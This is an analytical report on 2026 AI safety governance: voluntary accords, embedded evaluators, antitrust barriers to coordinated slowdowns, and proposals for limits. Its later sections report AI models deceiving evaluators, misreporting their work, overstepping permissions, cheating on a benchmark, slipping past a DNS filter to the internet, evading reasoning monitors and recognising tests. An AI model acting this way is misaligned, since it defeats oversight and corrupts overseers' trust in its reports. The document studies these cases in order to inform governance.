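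The accord's commitments are voluntary for now. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord provides for no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose its own. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the Boeing 737 Max as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result.

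The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some after its AI task force met with the companies. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
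| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

A company can meet the December deadlines by naming a team, signing a contract and publishing a timetable it wrote itself. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The January standards are internal, so one company's minimum may be much lower than another's.

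The accord does not limit how fast companies train models or when they release them. The promise to fix problems might delay a model, but a company can keep training or selling it while working on the fix. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, signed the accord and praised it, although he had not endorsed the September call for a slowdown. He gave up little by signing. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product.

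### How much the evaluators can see

In September Amodei and Altman had both promised embedded evaluators access close to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

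METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has no such tie to Anthropic. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticize these redactions publicly but may not reveal what they cover. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

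METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started in that tier, reviewing one chapter of the company's August Risk Report.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Amodei himself compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and a large bank has whole teams of supervisors. METR's earlier work at OpenAI supports Krell's point, because its investigators had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts of a single incident.

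OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each one will do.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, though METR had proposed a broad survey |
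| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors' access includes unreleased models, training data and source code where their task requires it. But they cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits whom they can talk to. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

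The more serious shortfall is that none of the four verifies whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to bargain when Altman had already promised it. The three have a grievance, but the published terms support their criticism. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms fall short, though he thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and the program is a worthwhile first step.

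OpenAI presents the program as fulfilling its commitment under the accord, which is plausible because that commitment covers much less than Altman promised. A company can therefore meet the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor without letting anyone check how fast it is moving.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to slow down together

Each company can admit evaluators or delay its own models without consulting anyone, but an agreement between competitors falls under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, which means they do not ask whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

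A pact to delay more capable models could count as a restriction of output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Customers would wait longer for products than they would under competition, while the companies would spend less on racing each other. If a court decided that the pact's only purpose was to slow production, the law firm thinks safety arguments would be unlikely to save it.

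In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. One of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a reason agencies may not be able to weigh safety against lost competition at all.

David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes the opposite view. Clubic quotes his argument that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also cites the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project. For instance, companies building a monitoring system together might argue that they needed to hold back certain models until it worked.

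John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and let any delay follow from those. Holland & Knight likewise contrasts an agreement to slow down collectively with one to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally but would not stop companies from racing, so these alternatives solve the problem only if the companies can do without a shared limit.

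Even an agreement on safety standards can break competition law if it stops companies from exceeding them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology for reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that set a common safety standard would have to leave each company free to exceed it.

### What companies can share, and what protection exists

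Under antitrust law, AI companies can share information about dangers more safely than information about their release plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that AI companies could share reports of misuse, flaws in models and defensive techniques on the same basis. Discussing release dates, spending on training or the pace of development is much riskier, because it reveals and may influence the plans on which rivals compete.

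By this reasoning, OpenAI could have warned other developers in May that its agents had found a way onto the internet, but it could not safely have agreed with them that all would pause training until every developer had closed such routes.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who used the phrase "moat-digging", suspects that the companies want regulation and an exemption to keep competitors out. His predecessor under President Biden, Lina Khan, thinks existing law is enough. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce surveyed also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance.

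Companies currently have little antitrust guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he would meet any frontier company that had a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. A company can also describe a plan to the department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law from the 1980s and 1990s, gives joint research some protection, but not enough to cover an agreement on the pace of development.

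Letters and guidance also leave private plaintiffs and state governments free to sue. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, a plaintiff named Buist brought an antitrust case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*). These are the four companies whose leaders had publicly backed a slowdown on the day the essay appeared. The plaintiff would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because public support for an idea is not one. But plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so even a doubtful claim can discourage companies from talking to each other.

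Encouragement from politicians does not remove the antitrust risk. On September 3, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), by the legislators behind the laws of New York, California and Illinois, asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it. Federal law may forbid such an agreement. The White House has brought the companies together under the accord, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from officials does not protect a cartel, so the companies would need a statute to protect them.

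Restricted access may also face an antitrust challenge. An April article in ProMarket, which aicentral summarizes, argued that Project Glasswing could violate the Sherman Act because its members shared technical information and had exclusive use of a superior model. The case against Glasswing looks weaker than the case against a pact to slow down, because Anthropic alone decided whom to supply and the partners were mostly its customers rather than its competitors, although Google, a competitor, was also a partner.

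The simplest way to avoid the antitrust problem is for the government to set the limit. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other, and the law also binds companies that would have refused to join one.

### What an outsider would have to observe

Any limit requires a way to check whether companies are complying, and the evidence needed depends on what is limited. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could limit the computing power they use for training, the kind of training runs they carry out, or the use of AI to improve AI. A fourth option is to limit how capable the finished model is.

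| What the limit covers | What an outsider would have to see | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Records of what every large group of chips is doing, including rented ones | Use more efficient methods, or record training as something else |
| Training runs | Start dates, plans, budgets and saved copies of the model | Split a run into smaller ones, or keep improving an existing model |
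| AI's role in research | Which models staff and agents use, and for what | Describe ordinary research as safety research |
| Ability of the model | Results of a common test, taken before internal use begins | Underperform on the test, or improve the model afterward |

Computing power is the easiest of these to observe from outside. OpenAI proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that an international authority could track computing and energy use, and that leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI's abilities. But computing power is a poor measure of progress when methods improve quickly. If efficiency tripled in a year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, a company would still achieve a threefold gain with its computing power frozen.

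Evaluators inside a company can see much more. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei therefore expects voluntary standards to work better once evaluators are there permanently. With METR's present access at Anthropic, an evaluator could probably confirm that a training run had not started. It would be harder to judge whether a new design had let the company do more with each chip, because evaluators have no access to the models' architecture.

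An outsider also needs to know what the company would otherwise have done. If a data center opens late or a training method fails, the company could present the delay as a safety measure. To rule this out, evaluators would have to see the company's schedule from before the announcement and ask engineers whether they were ready to start. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

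The findings also have to arrive quickly, before a company that cheats can build a lead. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. That schedule may be fast enough for learning about flaws in training, but four months is longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies. A joint limit would need evaluators at Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they would have to be able to report a suspected breach within days.

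OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. OpenAI's own assessors cannot give those rivals the same assurance about OpenAI, because it has not asked the assessors to check its compliance.

### China and the models anyone can download

Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared that the United States would lose ground to China. Amodei gives a similar reason for opposing a complete pause, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He adds that AI has great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks which reason is decisive. He argues that Amodei should support a pause that includes China if China is the real obstacle, and should say so if he would oppose even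 that.

The fear of China limits how much extra time a slowdown can provide, whatever speed the Americans choose. Suppose they are nine months ahead and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans stop, they lose their lead in nine months. If they move at half speed, they lose it in 18 months, during which they make nine months' worth of progress. Either way, they gain nine months to work on safety. A gentler slowdown spreads the same nine months over a longer period, which may suit research that depends on studying new models.

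However, Chinese developers might not keep up their pace. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei is too pessimistic, because China could catch up to the frontier without being able to push far beyond it on its own. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten chip controls to hold Chinese developers back further, and he supports limits on Chinese access to data centers abroad for the same reason.

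In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline might make an agreement more likely if reports of accidents convince both governments that they face the same danger, although it would not show how fast either country is training models. Neither government seems convinced so far. Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's appeal as coming from a "Cold War playbook".

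Open-weight models make the problem harder, because nobody can recall them. The best are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by about three to seven months. An American limit on release would therefore delay a dangerous ability by roughly that long unless Chinese developers also held back. Anyone can test an open-weight model to find out how capable it is, which removes one difficulty.

### Amodei's five principles

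On November 30, Amodei proposed that Congress pass a law for companies at or near the frontier, because voluntary measures leave the public exposed to any company that refuses to take them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe his five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to report serious incidents.
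- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
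- **Pacing.** An agency would set thresholds of ability and could block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

The law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in October had leaked. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part about whether it would override state laws.

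The waiting period is the most specific of these proposals. In full recursive self-improvement, each model builds the next without human help. A 90-day wait would limit this process to at most about four models a year, however fast training became, and a 60-day wait would limit it to about six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would allow 26. The two longer waits would give people at least two or three months to study each model before it influenced its successor. But a wait does not limit how much better each model is than the last, so one very large jump could still take regulators by surprise.

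American companies would lose part of their lead under a rule of this kind if China did not adopt it. If each wait delayed the next model by the full length of the wait, a lead of six to twelve months would be gone after two to six generations of models. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

Someone would have to define a "much more capable" model and decide what counts as safety work. An evaluator would also need records of which models a company's researchers and agents were using. Mowshowitz likes the principles but doubts that risk reports or audits would restrain a company determined to satisfy only the letter of the law. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law, separate from the policy it actually follows.

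Other critics worry about the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, as saying that Amodei had thought at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. His objection is a good argument for giving companies a right of appeal and making the agency publish its reasons. The June order against Fable 5 had already shown the risk of omitting these safeguards.

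### OpenAI's tiers

Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that people could still monitor what their models were doing.

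OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed this on November 22. The test gives the model a passage it has never seen and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

−(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ).

A perfect predictor would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the correct token, and a score of 0.76 to 47 per cent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's published results.

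| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further new abilities expected, but OpenAI does not know which |

The measure has an advantage over counting chips because the score improves with better methods as well as with more computing power. A developer can also calculate the score before further training turns the model into a product. By publishing its scores, OpenAI gave up some secrecy, since competitors could see how far it had got.

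But perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Those years brought reasoning models and much more capable AI. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that. It might also have missed the danger behind the Hugging Face attack, since some of the worst behavior developed during reinforcement learning.

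Comparing companies is difficult too. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code, which its rivals do not have. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The first has a loss of 1.00 per token and the second 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct this, but a company that trained on more code would still have an advantage on a test made of code. An independent body could reduce that advantage by keeping a varied set of secret texts and running the test itself.

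Pachocki acknowledges several of these weaknesses, and he did not say where the first limit should be. He suggests that developers stop there until they have, for example, a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to it. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity in the standards meetings that the companies promised under the accord. An agreement there to stop at a certain score would limit product development and therefore carry antitrust risk.

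### Who could enforce a limit

Amodei and OpenAI both want companies to stay below a certain level of model ability until their safeguards are good enough. Amodei would give a government agency the power to stop a company from going further. OpenAI does not say who would enforce its limits or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Neither has proposed a figure for the first threshold.

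*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast abilities grow, the power a joint slowdown needs. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028, but Pachocki expects AI to produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

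## September to November 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic hold back on their own

While Congress considered bills that would take years to slow anything, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back without waiting for a law or for assurance that their rivals would do the same. On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models.

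### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's researchers raised the concern during internal testing. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive in alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. She said it also continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

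However, Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less "lazy" than GPT-6 Astra. Jain said there was a trade-off, because OpenAI wants a model that respects its limits but keeps working when a task gets hard. A model finishes less work if it stops to ask at every obstacle, but training it to keep going may lead it to get around obstacles without asking. The same training may therefore produce both the persistence that customers want and the overreach that worried OpenAI, although the company was still looking for the cause.

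When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers kept access to the existing models. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, as did GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI had launched the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). OpenAI also hoped to build later GPT-6 models from GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, so it expected to keep the result of pretraining. It never released GPT-6.1 Astra. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched.

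OpenAI had reasons besides safety to hold the model back. An agent that misreports its work and oversteps its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The company was also under political pressure from an upcoming Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents and a lawsuit that Florida's attorney general filed in June. But the timing was commercially awkward, because the cancellation came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, where it has shown new products in the past. The case is good evidence that a company will cancel a launch alone when the fault would also annoy its customers, but much weaker evidence of what a company would do with a dangerous ability that customers wanted to buy.

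### The 11-day pause in training

OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models for 11 days that autumn, but for a different reason. On September 20 an agent in a training run was supposed to identify information about a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, when the agent's search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines, which failed at first. It guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information, and searched a copy of that test for the answer. It also found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot on the live internet.

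OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run, and then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the reward signal had correctly penalized the behavior. After the Hugging Face attack, correcting what models are rewarded for had looked like one of the best uses of a delay, but in this case the reward needed no correction. A penalty only discourages a behavior after the model has tried it, so the model has to stay isolated while it learns.

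OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after pausing it, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the internet. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and cut off internet access for its models in training. Brotli's developers released a corrected version, so the pause also benefited people outside OpenAI.

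No outsider decided whether the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, which had carried out a pilot review earlier in the year, reported on October 22 that they had found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI published its account of the restart on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when rivals take a long time to notice a change of speed, and a rival trying to match this pause would have faced such a delay.

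It was OpenAI's second such pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the first, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold at the time, and the company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two pauses total about 25 days. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks later.

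The permanent safeguards may slow OpenAI's work more than the pauses did. Its new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with a fixed number of chips would then have about 83 per cent of its computing power left for the work itself. It would lose the other 17 per cent for as long as the monitoring continued, whereas an 11-day pause takes away 3 per cent of a year.

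### Was the replacement safer?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 had not been good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra had only partly solved the second problem, according to OpenAI's own tests. Its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

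The seven weeks therefore seem to have brought OpenAI roughly back to where it was in early September, with a more capable model. Mowshowitz thinks this amounts to losing ground, because the tests should be getting harder and the scores more misleading. The system card gives some support for his point about the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test will score the same as one that always behaves well. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

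OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its safety framework, and it was the first model OpenAI had released with that rating. OpenAI tightened access to the model's riskiest uses, so that at launch only organizations it had separately approved for Daybreak Red could get fewer refusals on cyber requests. OpenAI had cancelled a model in September because it was untrustworthy, which is evidence that the company had a minimum standard for trustworthiness. The cancellation did not set a limit on ability, and in November OpenAI released a model that was more useful for building further AI, with additional safeguards.

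### What Anthropic stopped, and what it did not

Anthropic had also paused once before. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the start of September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave pretraining researchers safety and security work, and paused new product features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

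The November measures were broader, and Amodei described them as proactive rather than a response to an incident. The six-week period applies to pretraining. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents it as a delay to a model's release, but the passage it quotes from Amodei's essay makes the end of the release pause depend on better classifiers.

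| Anthropic's measure | What it stops | What can continue | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training the next model | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models | January at the earliest, later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Internal use and sales of existing models | Misuse classifiers that meet Anthropic's standard |
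| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one new frontier model by staff | Testing and limited use | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Trial waiting period | Using a new frontier model to research its successors | Safety research | 14 days |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused "the general release of new frontier models", which pushed back some launches. Under that wording, Anthropic could still give new models to vetted users, as it did with Mythos Preview in April, but it is unclear from the wording whether it is doing so. The stated reason for the pause was that Anthropic had found its classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. That would be consistent with continued access for vetted partners, who have often used models with fewer classifiers than the public gets. The pause is a return to gated access if those partners are still receiving new models, and otherwise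 goes further than anything Anthropic did in the spring.

The pause did not affect existing products. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. The newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. A company that has just launched its best model loses little by pausing releases for a few weeks. It loses more as the model ages and rivals improve on it, so Anthropic will find the pause harder to maintain if the classifiers take until spring than if they are ready by January.

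The measures deal with different dangers. Better classifiers help against customers who misuse a model, but do nothing about a model that breaks out during a test. The pretraining delay gives Anthropic time to set up new computing systems that make the next model's parameters harder to steal, and to work on that model's alignment. The limit on internal deployment is most relevant to the summer's incidents, because it restricts what a model can do inside the company while staff are still learning how it behaves.

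*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also reassigning staff. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the people it moved in the summer were product engineers who could return when their security work was done, but the first group in the autumn came from the teams that build the models and moved indefinitely. If that group stays in its new roles, the loss to those teams may slow Anthropic for longer than the six-week delay will.

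Anthropic's 14-day wait is the clearest measure of how much less a company will do alone. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If he thinks safety requires 60 days, waiting 46 days less is a concession to competition. He may also want to see how a short wait works before lengthening it, which would be sensible, but Anthropic does not have to lengthen it.

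### Did anyone take advantage?

Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last, Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site and a weak source for anything beyond the dates, reported that Google ranked Neon first on an independent index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Anthropic's wait is meant to slow.

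These releases show what a company risks by holding back a model, but they are poor evidence of how Google responds to restraint, because the last one came out 12 days before Amodei's announcement and Google must have trained all four well before that. They are more relevant to OpenAI, which released no new Astra model between its September cancellation and November 17. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 during that time.

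OpenAI does not seem to have fallen behind as a result. It said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of models' overall ability. Both companies had paused some training for a few weeks in the summer, so neither had gained a lead while the other was paused. Each had paused to deal with its own incidents, without any agreement between them, but the result was a little like a short joint slowdown by two of the leading companies. Nothing suggests that Google joined it.

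It is too early to know whether Anthropic's pretraining delay will put it behind its rivals. A model whose pretraining starts in January will not reach customers for months, and no gap between it and a rival's model could appear before then. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how small the leads are. But Anthropic chose to pause briefly nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone, which suggests that it could have kept a promise limited to a month or two all along.

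Amodei's case for acting alone rests on what he calls a race to the top. He writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. If this works, restraint makes up for some of what a company loses by bringing it recruits and influence, so the company can hold back more on its own. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy without losing much. A company might copy the 14-day wait to help its hiring, but it seems less likely to give up six weeks of a close race for that reason.

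He also admits that being in front speeds up the whole field, and he concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in front. The footnote weakens the argument against pausing. In February, Anthropic's leaders had worried that a company that fell behind would lose its credibility and influence, but it loses less by slowing if it can still influence others without leading. Mowshowitz emphasizes this point and adds that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safer practice. He thinks the safer practice is not worth the faster race, because he considers Anthropic's own standards far too low.

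### The shares go up

When the market opened on November 30, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent. They had been trading on the Nasdaq for only 11 days. The company's market value had reached $2 trillion on the first day and had since fallen to about $1.3 trillion. A 7 per cent rise was therefore worth roughly $90 billion, more than Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion in July. Investors could hardly have valued six extra weeks of safety work so highly, and must have been reacting to other things too.

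Nolan reports one possible explanation. Over the preceding weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were overblown or based on wrong information. Investors may have taken a delay for security reasons as a sign that the next model would be extraordinarily powerful. They may equally have been relieved that no incident had caused the delay. One morning's opening price is not enough to establish which explanation is right, or to show that markets reward restraint in general. It is some evidence against the fear that a listed company's share price will fall immediately if it delays a model.

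Anthropic had given buyers of its shares some warning in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it down, so investors who disliked that risk could have stayed away. OpenAI, still private, was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, after canceling one model and pausing training twice. Investors in both companies seem to have tolerated delays of a few weeks, but nobody has asked them to accept a delay of a year.

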